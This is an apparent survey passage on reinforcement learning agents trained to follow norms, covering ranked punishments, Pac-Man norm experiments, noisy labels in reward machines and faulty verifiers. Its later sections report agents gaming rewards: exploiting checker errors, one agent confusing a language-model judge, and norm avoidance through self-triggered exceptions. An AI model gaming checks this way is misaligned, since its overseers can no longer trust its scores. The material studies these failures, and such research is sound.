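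AJAR's experiments give little evidence about which method is best. The agents scored above 0.9 with all three methods. The minimum of the judges' scores can be that high only if every judge usually gives a high score, so the values can't have conflicted much by the end of training.

Chaput also mentions leximin, a method from social choice theory. It compares two options by their worst scores, then by their second-worst scores if the worst are equal, and so on. Its ranking would reflect an improvement in the other scores even if one judge's score were stuck. But leximin only ranks options, and a learning agent needs numbers that it can add up over time.

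### When a rule is already broken

Some rules apply only after a violation. AIhub gives an example from driving:

1. Always keep 10 metres between your car and the vehicles in front of and behind it.
2. If the vehicle behind is closer than 10 metres, slow down to leave more space in front.

The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The driver can't make the other vehicle back off, but can at least leave enough room to brake gently. In another example, from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent must keep a medicine cabinet full and must place an order if it isn't. The researchers also checked whether a simulated agent had such a secondary duty by forcing it to make a wrong move and then working out what it ought to do from there.

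A single punishment for any violation gives the agent no reason to obey the second rule:

| Action when the vehicle behind is too close | Rules broken | Same punishment for any violation | Number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 and 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Slow down | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Slowing down takes more time, so the agent keeps its speed. A larger punishment would not help, because it would lower the value of both actions equally.

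The normative supervisor had this weakness when Neufeld first used it as a judge in 2022. In a later test, Neufeld trained the merchant with the "pacifist" norms, including the duty to give up its goods if attacked in a dangerous area. The merchant could not avoid the first dangerous area on the map. It received the same punishment whether it fought or gave up the goods, so it fought and kept them.

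Neufeld's answer in 2024 was violation counting. For each action, the program counts the things that the theorem prover can show to be obligatory but cannot show to be the case. This takes no extra calls to the prover, because the query that detects a violation also supplies the count. The agent then chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the highest Q-value for the norms, which means the fewest expected steps with a violation, discounted over time.
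2. Among these, it keeps the actions that break the fewest rules now.
3. Among these, it takes the action with the highest Q-value for the task.

With this method, the merchant gave up its goods in the first area and avoided the second. On another map, it entered a dangerous area because the detour around it led through two more. An agent that gave priority to the second stage would have taken the detour.

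Neufeld proves that this policy minimises the expected discounted number of steps with a violation. The first stage treats a step that breaks five rules like a step that breaks one, so the agent prefers a single step with five violations to two steps with one each. The number of violations only decides between actions that tie in the first stage. Fighting and giving up the goods tie exactly because both end the attack, but ties would be rarer in an environment with more randomness.

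Counting also gives every rule the same weight, even when the logic already determines which rule matters more. For example, one norm forbids speeding, and another requires it if your child is dying and you are driving to the hospital. If the designer ranks the second norm higher, it overrides the first and the agent receives no punishment for speeding. Neufeld considers this appropriate when the conflict is outside the agent's control. If the agent's own actions led to the conflict, a smaller punishment might still be useful to encourage the agent to avoid such situations.

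Other rules conflict only because of the circumstances. On some maps, an agent cannot obey both "reach the market before sunset" and "stay out of dangerous areas", even though there is no contradiction for the logic to resolve. Neufeld left such cases to future work.

### Ranking the norms

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues addressed these conflicts with ordered normative restraining bolts. The designer describes each violation with a formula, as in the earlier normative bolts, but ranks the norms instead of choosing the punishments:

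Φ = ⟨L, {φ₁, …, φₙ}, >⟩

L is again the labelling function, φ₁, …, φₙ are the violation formulas, and > is the ranking, which is lexicographic. The designer wants the policies with the lowest discounted count of violations of the top norm. Among those, the designer wants the policies with the lowest discounted count for the second norm, and so on. The task matters only in choosing among the policies that remain after all the norms have been applied.

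Each norm becomes a separate objective, with a reward of −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The agent learns a Q-function for each norm and one for the task, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q_task + r₁Q₁ + … + rₙQₙ

The punishments r₁, …, rₙ must be large enough to enforce the ranking. A program computes them before training:

1. It runs convex hull value iteration. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates an estimate of the best return from each state. This version keeps a set of vectors for each state, with one number per objective. The set covers every policy that is best for some choice of punishments.
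2. It picks the vector that comes first in the ranking, V*.
3. It solves a linear program to find the smallest punishments that make V* the best choice:

minimise r₁ + … + rₙ, subject to w · V* ≥ w · V + ε for every other vector V

Here w = (r₁, …, rₙ, 1), every punishment rᵢ is positive, and ε is a small positive margin. Suppose there is one norm and two policies. One policy obeys the norm and earns 80 from the task, and the other breaks it once and earns 100. The condition is 80 ≥ 100 − r + ε, so the punishment r must be at least 20 + ε.

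Value iteration uses the environment's transition probabilities, so the designer needs a model of the environment to compute the punishments, even though the agent can learn without one.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that, without a ranking, there is a policy that does as well as possible on every norm at once, provided that every state has an action that is optimal for all of them. A dilemma violates this condition. They also prove that, with a ranking, a best policy always exists, even in a dilemma, and that every policy that is optimal with the computed punishments is best according to the ranking. This last result covers only optimal policies, so it gives no guarantee for an agent that has not finished learning.

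They tested the method on the merchant. The merchant's most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the second was to stay out of dangerous areas. To reach the market, it had to cross at least one such area. When staying out of dangerous areas was its only norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area, avoided a second one with more resources beyond it, and arrived on time.

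The computed punishments were 15.5 for being late and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm can have the smaller punishment because a punishment only has to offset what the agent would gain by breaking the norm. The merchant already has a reason to reach the market, since it earns rewards there. If the trip is worth 50 to it, ignoring discounting, crossing the dangerous area leaves it with a net loss of 57.5 − 50 = 7.5, so any punishment above 7.5 for being late is enough to make it go. The merchant has no such reason to obey the prohibition on dangerous areas, because the route through the second one offers more resources.

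The right punishment for a norm also depends on the other norms. In the next case study, Neufeld and colleagues returned to the pacifist norms and forced the merchant to keep moving towards the market. The program now computed punishments of only 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for not giving up the goods, compared with the 5 and 120 they had earlier set by hand. The punishment for entering can probably be smaller here because a merchant that enters a dangerous area can already expect to lose its goods or receive the larger punishment.

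The third case study tested a change of norms. The merchant was not allowed to take wood, but from step 15 it could take some if it had none. The computed punishment was 88.1. The merchant passed the first tree, took wood from the second and left the others alone. Because each norm has its own Q-function, a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero. This may require solving the linear program again, but not the slower value iteration. However, the stored Q-values are still based on the agent later behaving as it did before the change, so the new combination may not be optimal.

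The main drawback is that computing the punishments takes a lot of time and memory. For the first case study, with two norms on a small map, it took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory. The number of vectors can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each additional norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton.

### When strict ranking is too strict

A strict ranking also ignores how large the difference between two options is. The self-driving car that puts avoiding collisions first would stay in the garage even if a trip carried only a one-in-a-million risk and staying broke many lower-ranked norms. Neufeld and colleagues argue in their 2026 work on deep reinforcement learning that this makes strict rankings unsuitable for environments where the agent can never fully rule out a violation. The Pac-Man agent had a similar problem under strict priority,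 where it never left its starting position in the large maze. Strict priority and a weighted sum had given identical results in the small maze, so a simple test can miss the problem.

One remedy is to tolerate small risks. The method Neufeld used for strict priority treats all actions whose Q-value for the norms is above a threshold as equally good. Neufeld set the threshold to 0, which allows no expected violations. A slightly negative threshold would let the car leave the garage, but the designer would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

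The 2026 system instead grades trained agents with a formula that treats the ranking less strictly:

ζ = score / maximum score + Σ b^w(i) · fᵢ

The score is an average over many games. fᵢ is 1 if the agent never violates norm i and 0 if the agent violates it as often as possible. w(i) is the norm's rank, which is higher for more important norms, and norms can share a rank. If b is large enough, the formula reproduces a strict ranking. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler used b = 10. With norms at ranks 2 and 1, the weights are then 100 and 10, so the score rises when violations of the higher norm increase by one percentage point and violations of the lower norm fall by more than ten.

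A search program uses ζ to find good sizes for ordinary punishments, and the agent learns from those punishments rather than receiving ζ as a reward. For each set of norms, the program tried 100 combinations of punishments between 50 and 5,000. It assessed each combination by averaging the results of five trained agents over 1,000 games each. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so a search with training runs of that length takes about 2,500 core-hours. This is far more computing time than the merchant needed, but the exact method would not have been feasible in Pac-Man.

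The maze has two ghosts and two power pellets, so Pac-Man can eat up to four ghosts per game. The researchers combined four norms:

- "vegan": do not eat ghosts;
- "blue allowed": an exception that permits eating the blue ghost;
- "hungry": eat a ghost before your score reaches 100;
- "penalty": after eating a ghost, stand still for one turn.

When "hungry" conflicted with a ban on eating ghosts, it had priority. For the final results, the researchers trained 20 agents per setting and tested each over 10,000 games:

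| Norms | Algorithm | Games in which "hungry" was violated | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vegan, blue allowed | DQN | – | 0.05 | 90% |
| vegan, blue allowed | PPO | – | 0.02 | 88% |
| hungry | DQN | 12% | – | 82% |
| hungry | PPO | 6% | – | 83% |
| hungry, vegan | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |
| hungry, vegan | PPO | 4% | 1.03 | 82% |
| hungry, vegan, blue allowed | DQN | 17% | 0.21 | 89% |
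| hungry, vegan, blue allowed | PPO | 5% | 0.40 | 86% |
| hungry, vegan, penalty | DQN | 12% | 0.86 | 77% |
| hungry, vegan, penalty | PPO | 3% | 1.10 | 90% |

Without norms, the DQN agents violated "hungry" in 65% of games and the PPO agents in 73%. They also ate about 1.8 orange ghosts, which are forbidden when blue ones are allowed, per game.

PPO handled the conflict between "hungry" and "vegan" well. An agent that gives priority to "hungry" has to eat one ghost per game, so PPO's average of 1.03 is close to the best possible. DQN did much worse, but the comparison is not entirely fair because DQN learned with punishments that had been chosen in a search using PPO.

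The agents also learned the contrary-to-duty obligation to stand still after eating a ghost. PPO violated it only about 32 times in 10,000 games, and DQN never did. The exception was harder for PPO, which ate only 0.73 blue ghosts per game when "vegan" was the only other norm, compared with 1.90 for DQN. The researchers think that PPO had trouble using the features it received to tell the ghosts apart.

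The search may not find the smallest or best punishments. For "vegan", it set the punishment at 1,637, although a ghost is worth only 200 points. In the merchant's world, its punishments differed from those of the exact method but led to the same policy. For DQN with "hungry", "vegan" and the exception, an alternative set of punishments reduced violations of "hungry" from 17% to 8% of games and forbidden ghosts from 0.21 to 0.05 per game.

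The researchers tested the effect of b using the norms from the last case. With a higher b, which makes the ranking stricter, the best agents violated "hungry" slightly less often but ate considerably more forbidden ghosts. This supports the objection to strict ranking, at least in this game. The designer still has to choose b, and its effect is hard to predict before running the search.

The researchers also trained DQN agents on images of the game. These agents learned "vegan" almost perfectly, eating 0.0009 ghosts per game, but with "hungry" they won only 65% of games on average. None learned to play well when the two norms conflicted. The punishment for not eating a ghost arrives long after the missed opportunity, and the researchers suspect that the agents could not connect it to that opportunity.

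The new agents were clearly better at "vegan" than two systems that plan ahead, judging by those systems' published results. They ate fewer than 0.01 ghosts per game, while Lopez-Miguel and colleagues' OFTEN-DEEPRL averaged 0.06 and Adam and Eiter's policy fixes averaged 0.19. With blue ghosts allowed, the results were about equal. The new agents needed more training experience but no model of the game.

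### Keeping the verdicts separate

A designer can also avoid combining the verdicts during training. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* argues that combining them into any single number loses information. For example, an agent that receives an average of 0.6 cannot tell whether all the judges gave 0.6 or they gave 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. It therefore cannot recognise the second case as a dilemma, and the designer has settled it in advance without knowing the situation.

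Chaput proposes sending the agent all the scores and letting its user set the priorities. One household might put equality between neighbours first, while another might choose affordability. A household could also have different priorities in winter and summer. The agent would learn separately how its actions affect each value and use the priorities only when it could not satisfy all the values at once.

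Separate signals also allow compromises that punishments cannot produce. Suppose three policies do equally well at the task. Policy A breaks the first norm ten times and never breaks the second, policy B does the reverse, and policy C breaks each norm six times. With punishments r₁ and r₂ per violation, their total penalties are 10r₁, 10r₂ and 6r₁ + 6r₂. The smaller of the first two is at most 5r₁ + 5r₂, so the agent never chooses C, even if the designer most wants to keep the larger of the two violation counts low. An agent with separate signals could aim for C, although this is harder to learn because standard algorithms rely on adding up a single reward.

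The agent still has to choose one action, so it needs some way to weigh the values. This raises the question of who should set the priorities. Chaput asks whether users could choose priorities that make their agent ignore a moral value altogether. The risk is serious in a shared energy grid, where a household that ignores equality leaves less energy for its neighbours. A designer could reduce this risk by fixing the priority of rules that protect other people and letting users rank only the rest.

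Chaput also suggests keeping the single reward but changing how the judges arrive at it. They could negotiate, or a further judge could combine their scores after looking at the agent's history. If the agent kept making the same mistake, for instance, this judge could give more weight to the neglected value, or set that value aside until the agent had learned the others.

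## Can the labels be trusted?

A correct rule gives a wrong verdict if its facts are wrong, no matter how a designer combines the verdicts. In the restraining-bolt design by De Giacomo and colleagues, the bolt has its own data on the guests at the party. If that data lists a fifteen-year-old as an adult, the bolt rewards the robot for serving her wine. The theorem prover in Neufeld's supervisor doesn't solve this problem, because its proof that an action is forbidden starts from the facts that the labels supply.

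Most of the methods assume that the labelling function never makes mistakes, and several researchers admit that this is unrealistic. In their work on deep reinforcement learning, Neufeld and colleagues call it a strong assumption for many real-world problems. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* calls it a key limitation of most methods that learn reward machines. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car at an intersection, which must determine from noisy or obstructed sensors whether a pedestrian is crossing. Rahmouni and Reis's ProbLog oracle uses probabilities only to predict where the obstacles will move next, and takes their current positions as given.

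### Small error rates add up

Take a detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of the steps where nothing happened. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 200 such steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Rare events cause a second problem. Suppose an event occurs on 1 step in 100, and the same detector catches 95% of events but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other steps. In 10,000 steps, it would raise 95 correct alarms for the 100 events and 99 false alarms on the other 9,900 steps. Only 95 / 194 ≈ 49% of the alarms would be correct, so if each alarm led to a punishment, about half of the punishments would be undeserved.

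*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* gives a similar example for the office grid, where 2 of the 108 squares have a coffee machine. If a sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, then when it reports coffee, the probability that there is any is only 0.65.

### One wrong label can decide a run

For the cleaning robot's wet-floor rule, a false label costs the robot one undeserved penalty and has no further effect on the verdicts. In a reward machine, the error stays in the machine's state. The table shows the coffee task with a single false label, at step 1:

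| Step | What happens | Label | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot is in the corridor | {coffee} | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 2 | It is still in the corridor | { } | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 3 | It enters the office without coffee | {office} | u₁ → end | 1 |

The labels at steps 2 and 3 are correct, but the robot earns the full reward even though it delivers nothing. A missed label is easier to repair. If the detector misses the coffee, the machine stays in u₀ and the robot can go back to the coffee station. A false "decoration" label can't be repaired, because it ends the run.

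Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of label errors in two small worlds. In CookieWorld, the agent presses a button and then looks for a cookie that appears in one of two rooms. In SymbolWorld, a sign at the start shows which symbol to collect. The researchers trained ten agents in each world with perfect labels and hand-written reward machines until every agent always succeeded. They then tested each agent in 1,000 runs, altering a given share of the labels by removing one fact or replacing it with a random one.

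| Labels altered | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

SymbolWorld looks robust mainly because a labeling error does serious harm only if it changes a particular fact at a particular moment. If the first label shows the wrong symbol, the machine moves to the state for that symbol, and the agent does the wrong task and fails even if every later label is correct. All failures in SymbolWorld came from collecting a wrong symbol, while in CookieWorld the agents ran out of time.

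The experiment covers random errors that appear only after training. Agents that had trained with noise might have learned to cope with some of it.

### Keeping a probability for each machine state

An agent that knows its labels are uncertain can avoid committing to a single machine state. Li and colleagues compare three ways of tracking the state:

1. The naive method takes the most likely label at each step and moves the machine accordingly.
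2. Independent belief updating keeps a probability for every machine state. The new probability of state u is the sum of P(u′) · P(σ) over all previous states u′ and labels σ for which δᵤ(u′, σ) = u.
3. Temporal dependency modelling trains a neural network to estimate the machine state directly from everything the agent has observed so far.

The second method treats repeated looks at the same thing as new evidence. In one test, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't tell gold from worthless pyrite. It believes there is a 0.3 probability that a certain square contains gold. If it digs there k times, the method puts the probability that it has found gold at 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.51 after two digs and 0.97 after ten. The true probability stays at 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the square contains gold.

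The other two tests in the table below use images. In one, an agent drives to pick up a package and later loses reward if it has run a red light. It cannot see the light while reversing. In the other, an agent has to make sure three kitchen chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done at the start, but the agent can only check from inside the kitchen.

| Method | Gold mine | Traffic light | Kitchen |
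|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | reverses through the intersection, even on red | does the chores |
| Independent updating | digs repeatedly in the same squares | waits for green | wanders around outside |
| Whole history | digs in several squares | waits for green | does the chores |

The naive driver reverses because the light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "no violation". The agent outside the kitchen makes the same mistake as the gold digger. It calculates that each chore has been done at some point with probability 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, so after ten steps, without having looked, it is 98% sure that each one has been done.

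Independent updating also cannot revise an earlier conclusion. If an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it ran a red light and then learns that the light was green, the probability should fall to zero. But if the machine has no transition out of the "ran a red light" state, the probability of that state cannot fall. Li and colleagues prove that when some facts are hidden, only the third method can be right in general.

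The third method did about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all of Li and colleagues' environments, but it needs the most information. They trained its network on 2,000 runs per environment, in which they knew the true machine state at every step. In the two image-based tests, they kept training it on data from the agent's own behaviour. A different reward machine would need a new network, and transitions that rarely occur in the data are hard to learn. In all three methods, the agents received the true rewards during training, so the failures in the table come from misjudging the machine state and not from rewards for false labels.

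A general-purpose model can sometimes supply the labels without special training. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o pictures of the traffic world and asked what colour the agent's square was, which is an easy test. With the first two methods, its labels were nearly as useful for estimating the machine state as those of a network trained for the purpose.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Learning a reward machine from examples is harder when the labels are noisy, because a machine that explains every run also has to explain the sensor errors. Prob-IRM, the method in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, proceeds as follows:

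1. It uses each sensor's known error rates and Bayes' rule to turn the sensor's output into a probability, such as the 0.65 for coffee.
2. From these probabilities, it draws ten possible sequences of labels for each run.
3. A logic-learning program looks for a machine that is simple and agrees with most of the sequences. It can leave an unlikely sequence unexplained at a small cost.
4. The agent trains with the new machine, using independent belief updating to track its state.
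5. If the estimated states at the end of runs often disagree with how the runs actually ended, the program learns a new machine.

The method therefore still needs someone, perhaps a human supervisor, who can tell for certain whether a run succeeded, failed or was left unfinished.

The researchers tested it in the office grid and in a world of moving coloured balls, mostly with noise in only one sensor. They set the noise so that an alarm was right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. This noise is milder than it sounds because, with two coffee machines in 108 squares, a sensor has to be right about 99.5% of the time for 80% of its alarms to be correct.

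Prob-IRM solved nearly all of the tasks at every noise level and usually did about as well as an agent with a hand-written machine, though it often took longer to train. The exception was a task with four places to visit in order, where it did worse at 80%. An earlier method that ignores noise did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. At 80%, Prob-IRM's performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If each of five detections is right with probability 0.8, all five are right in about a third of runs.

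The most realistic test replaced the artificial sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random runs. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of events detected, averaged 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for the squares the agent must avoid. Neither Prob-IRM nor the hand-written machine reached the best possible performance with these labels. This is especially worrying for rule-based rewards because the least reliable label was for the squares the agent was prohibited from entering.

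Prob-IRM also inherits the problem of repeated evidence. If the agent keeps bumping into a wall next to the presumed coffee machine and so stays where it is, the probability that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. This had little effect in the paper's experiments.

The methods address different kinds of noise and depend on different things being known for certain:

| Method | Noise it handles | What must be correct |
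|---|---|---|
| Whole-history tracking (Li and colleagues) | uncertain labels, including hidden facts and repeated errors | rewards and machine states during training |
| Prob-IRM | independent sensor errors with known rates | how each run ended |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* | random variation in the rewards | the labels |

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

Labels can be wrong even with proof checkers, which work on exact symbols instead of sensor data. When a language model translates a theorem into Lean, the translation serves as the label. Lean checks the proof against this translation, not against the original theorem. If the translation contains an impossible assumption, such as an even prime number greater than 2, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from it.

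Jana and colleagues separate four requirements for a translated proof: the file is well formed, the proof has no gaps, the formal theorem means the same as the original, and the formal proof follows the original argument. Lean can certify only the first two. No algorithm can decide the last two in general, so they need a judge.

Researchers measure fidelity in several ways. The equivalence test in Jana and colleagues' reward is sound, but it needs a correct formal version to compare with, which new research rarely has. A language model can instead compare the formal statement with the original text, but it may be wrong. Researchers less often check whether a proof follows the original argument. Jana and colleagues left this requirement out of their reward because the available checks use language-model judges, which are slow and don't always give the same answer.

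Jana and colleagues cite ShadowBench, a set of 178 research-level problems, on which Lean accepted the best agent's statements in 61.8% of cases, but the statements had the right meaning in only 11.2%. A reward for passing Lean's check would therefore have been wrong in most of the cases where it was given. They also cite FaithformBench, which found that models often silently repair a faulty step in the original proof, so the formal version passes even though the original argument does not work.

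Newer systems do much better. Jana and colleagues tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on their own set of 771 problems. Within four attempts, it correctly translated and proved 41.9% of them without their system and 79.8% with it. The remaining fifth includes theorems it failed to prove as well as ones it mistranslated. People can also write the formal statements to be proved themselves, as mathematicians did for the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so that nobody has to trust the model's reading of the theorem.

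### Is perception a separate problem?

Neufeld and colleagues argue that assuming a labelling function lets them separate norm compliance from label extraction, which another technique such as object detection could handle. This separation lets a designer install a better detector without rewriting the norms. It also lets researchers test, without building a vision system, whether an agent learns a difficult set of norms.

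The kind of error determines whether the separation holds during training. Suppose the cleaning robot's moisture sensor misses 20% of wet floors at random. The expected penalty for driving fast there falls from 5 to 4, and the designer can restore it by raising the penalty to 6.25. Now suppose the sensor fails only on glossy tiles, which have 20% of the wet spots. The overall error rate is the same, but driving fast on wet glossy tiles is never penalized, and raising the penalty doesn't change that. The robot will learn to speed there without any information about the sensor.

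In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) described this problem in general terms. An agent may prefer states in which a sensory error gives it the maximum reward although the true reward is small. They found that standard methods do poorly even under strong simplifying assumptions. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge robots' behaviour, warns that training moves the agent towards the judge's errors, an effect that Mahmoud and colleagues saw with rubric judges. A correction made once therefore stops working after the next round of training.

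Even random errors can be worth exploiting when a reward machine stores them. Consider an agent that stays in the office, with a false coffee alarm on 1% of steps. Once an alarm moves the machine to u₁, the next step in the office earns 1. With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth

0.01γ / (1 − 0.99γ) ≈ 0.50

Fetching real coffee is worth less than waiting for a false alarm if the round trip takes more than 70 steps, ignoring any false alarms along the way. A better detector makes waiting less attractive. With a false alarm on 0.1% of steps, waiting is worth only about 0.09.

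Most of the direct evidence comes from language models, where researchers can compare a faulty checker with a reliable one. If a checker wrongly accepts a share α of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share β of correct ones, both at random, the expected reward for an answer that is correct with probability q is

α + (1 − α − β)q

As long as α + β is below 1, better answers still earn more on average. The experiments compared in *Checking the Checkers* (2026) mostly fit this formula. In one set, models still learned, though sometimes more slowly, when up to 40% of the verdicts were flipped, and learned nothing at 50%. But one model collapsed at 30%, so the formula does not guarantee stable training.

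Systematic errors are more dangerous, but only if the model can find them. In another experiment covered by *Checking the Checkers*, training collapsed in five of ten runs after the model discovered answers that the judge wrongly accepted, 88% of which were empty. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained the same model against several deliberately weakened checkers while an exact checker measured its true score. It concludes that models exploit checkers that overrate behaviour the models can reach. Excessive strictness did less harm. In two runs with an outdated checker, the final training rewards were only 0.62 and 0.46, but the model's true score rose from 0.73 to 0.88 and 0.84. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to write outputs that confused a language-model judge into accepting them, and an additional check stopped this.

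The two kinds of error therefore deserve different treatment. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends looking for wrongly accepted answers before training starts, because these are more closely linked to reward hacking than wrongly rejected ones. In a system that punishes violations, the equivalent error is a missed violation. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer violations, but the extra false alarms could make the agent too cautious.

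A designer cannot tell from the training data alone whether an agent is exploiting errors in the verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this by comparing two cases with identical verdicts. In one, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. Training depends only on the verdicts, so it produces the same record in both cases. A monitor that uses only this record must either raise a false alarm in the first case or miss the problem in the second. The designer therefore needs an outside source of truth. *No Free Checker* suggests scoring the agent's behaviour a second time with a panel of checkers that played no part in training. An agent that has really improved should pass both tests.

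The experiments with reward machines do not settle the dispute, because they were not designed to test whether agents seek out detector errors. Li and colleagues trained with true rewards, and some of their agents still ended up where they could not see, such as the one that reversed through the intersection. In another of their tests, a robot had to touch a pillar of a given colour, and its position was most uncertain near the distance that counted as touching. Agents in that test could learn to move closer until the label was clear. A more direct test would punish agents using a learned detector's labels and count their violations using the true labels. *No Free Checker* describes the corresponding question for robots as largely unexplored: how far training can go before a learned checker's score stops tracking how well the robot does the task.

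## Do agents follow the purpose of a rule or only its wording?

Suppose the cleaning robot's sensors never fail and its penalties are large enough to deter violations. To keep the furnishings clean, the designer wrote a rule that after crossing a wet floor, the robot must stay off the carpet until its wheels are dry. The robot could still learn to dry its wheels on the curtains. The label "dry" would be true, the automaton would return the correct verdict, and the robot would lose no reward, even though it had dirtied the curtains.

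This is reward hacking, and better labels or a better conversion rule cannot prevent it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz's thesis, defines reward hacking as optimising the reward function the designer wrote while doing poorly on an unknown one that would produce the behaviour the designer wants. The learning algorithm has access only to the written function, so a rule's purpose affects the agent only where it changes a verdict. If two behaviours get the same verdicts, the agent picks the one with the higher task reward. The merchant who stalls to collect rewards for compliance is also optimising the written function.

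### Exceptions as loopholes

The thesis uses the term norm avoidance for cases where an agent formally follows a norm but gets around its purpose, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. People do this too. Dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because some people wanted a permitted reason to go outside. People who already had a dog, or wanted one anyway, did nothing wrong by walking it. In one version of the vegan Pac-Man game, the agent is allowed to eat an orange ghost in self-defense when the ghost is right next to it. This gives the agent an incentive to approach orange ghosts so that it can eat them for points.

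A norm is "defeated" when an exception applies to it. Acting against a defeated norm is not a violation, so a system that punishes only violations does not discourage it. Alcaraz considers it acceptable in two situations:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no way to reach its goal while complying.
- The agent defeated the norm while pursuing another goal in full compliance, and it could not have reached that goal otherwise.

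In all other situations, it is norm avoidance. The definition as printed requires both conditions, but the thesis accepts behaviour that meets only one, so presumably either condition is enough.

The thesis tests six cases:

| Case | Situation | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A car may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. The road is blocked, and there is no other route. | Drive on the pavement |
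| 2 | The same, but there is a longer route. | Take the longer route |
| 3 | A building may buy from the national grid only if it got less than the optimal amount from the shared pool. It could take less on purpose. | Take the optimal amount and buy nothing |
| 4 | The same, but the building takes less in order to share with its neighbours, which is also a goal. | Share, then buy |
| 5 | A tram may speed only if it is late. It could wait for more passengers and then speed. | Leave on time |
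| 6 | The same, but serving a busy stop is also a goal. | Wait, obey the speed limit and shorten the next stop |

To tell these cases apart, the agent learns separate Q-functions for the task reward, reaching goals, defeating norms, acting against norms (defeated or not), and violations. The agent is responsible for a norm's defeat if it could have chosen an action with a better Q-value for defeats. The system keeps a record of this for the rest of the run.

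The Q-functions for defeats and non-compliance keep only the worst value along a path. If they added up the values, an exception that lasts ten steps would count ten times, and an agent would seem responsible for it just because the agent took a longer route.

Alcaraz compares three methods, each of which ranks the Q-functions strictly:

1. Lex first minimises violations, then acts against norms that the agent itself defeated, and finally maximises the reward.
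2. Lex-C adds two steps before the reward. It maximises the number of goals reached, then minimises all acts against norms, including norms that something else defeated.
3. Lex-O uses the same ranking as Lex-C but excuses the agent if it defeated the norm on the best path to another goal, as long as it expected to comply fully on that path.

In case 5, the tram is late only if it waits, so a tram that waits is responsible for the exception. If it then speeds, it commits no violation, but the second step of Lex counts the speeding against it. Leaving on time avoids this, so Lex chooses it.

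An agent that only maximised the reward behaved correctly in only case 1. Lex was correct in four cases. In case 2, it drove on the pavement despite the longer route, because it had not caused the obstacle. Lex-C was correct in every case except case 4, where it reached only one of its two goals. Lex-O was correct in all six. Alcaraz concedes that some readers may prefer Lex-C's behaviour in case 4.

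These results show that the definitions can separate the cases they were written for, but the environments have only a few states and no randomness. The reward-maximising agent is also a weak baseline because it violated the norm outright in cases 3, 4 and 6. An agent that minimised violations first and then maximised reward would have shown how often existing systems avoid norms.

Other problems would appear in larger environments. The definition of responsibility has no threshold, so an agent counts as responsible for an exception if its action makes the exception even slightly more likely than another action would. For Lex-C and Lex-O, the designer also has to specify which steps reach a goal, and omitting a legitimate goal makes the agent too strict. Alcaraz adds that none of the methods covers agents that create exceptions for one another.

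### Hoarding energy to give it away

An agent can also exploit a rule that has no exceptions. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* gives the example of a building that stores a lot of energy in one hour and gives it away in the next, which earns it praise for generosity. Chaput calls the example fictional, and AJAR's experiments did not produce this behaviour.

AJAR's "simple" conversion rule shows how an agent can gain reward by storing energy and then giving it away. The rule sets the reward to the share of pros among the surviving pros and cons, or to 0.5 if there are none. Suppose one pro and four cons survive in the hour when the building stores energy, and only the pro "gave energy" survives in the hour when it gives the energy away. The rewards are then 0.2 and 1. Chaput's fix is to add an argument, "stored a lot of energy in the previous hour", that attacks "gave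 energy".

| Argument graph | Storing | Giving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| With the new argument | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

If an ordinary building earns 0.5 every hour, hoarding pays under the original graph but not after the repair.

The repaired graph still has a loophole, because the building can store energy, do nothing for an hour and then give the energy away. The new argument does not apply, because the building stored nothing in the previous hour. If the idle hour scores 0.5, the average is (0.2 + 0.5 + 1) / 3 ≈ 0.57, again above 0.5. To close this loophole, the designer has to give the judges a longer memory. As a side effect, the new argument also denies credit to a building that stored surplus energy and then helped a neighbour in need.

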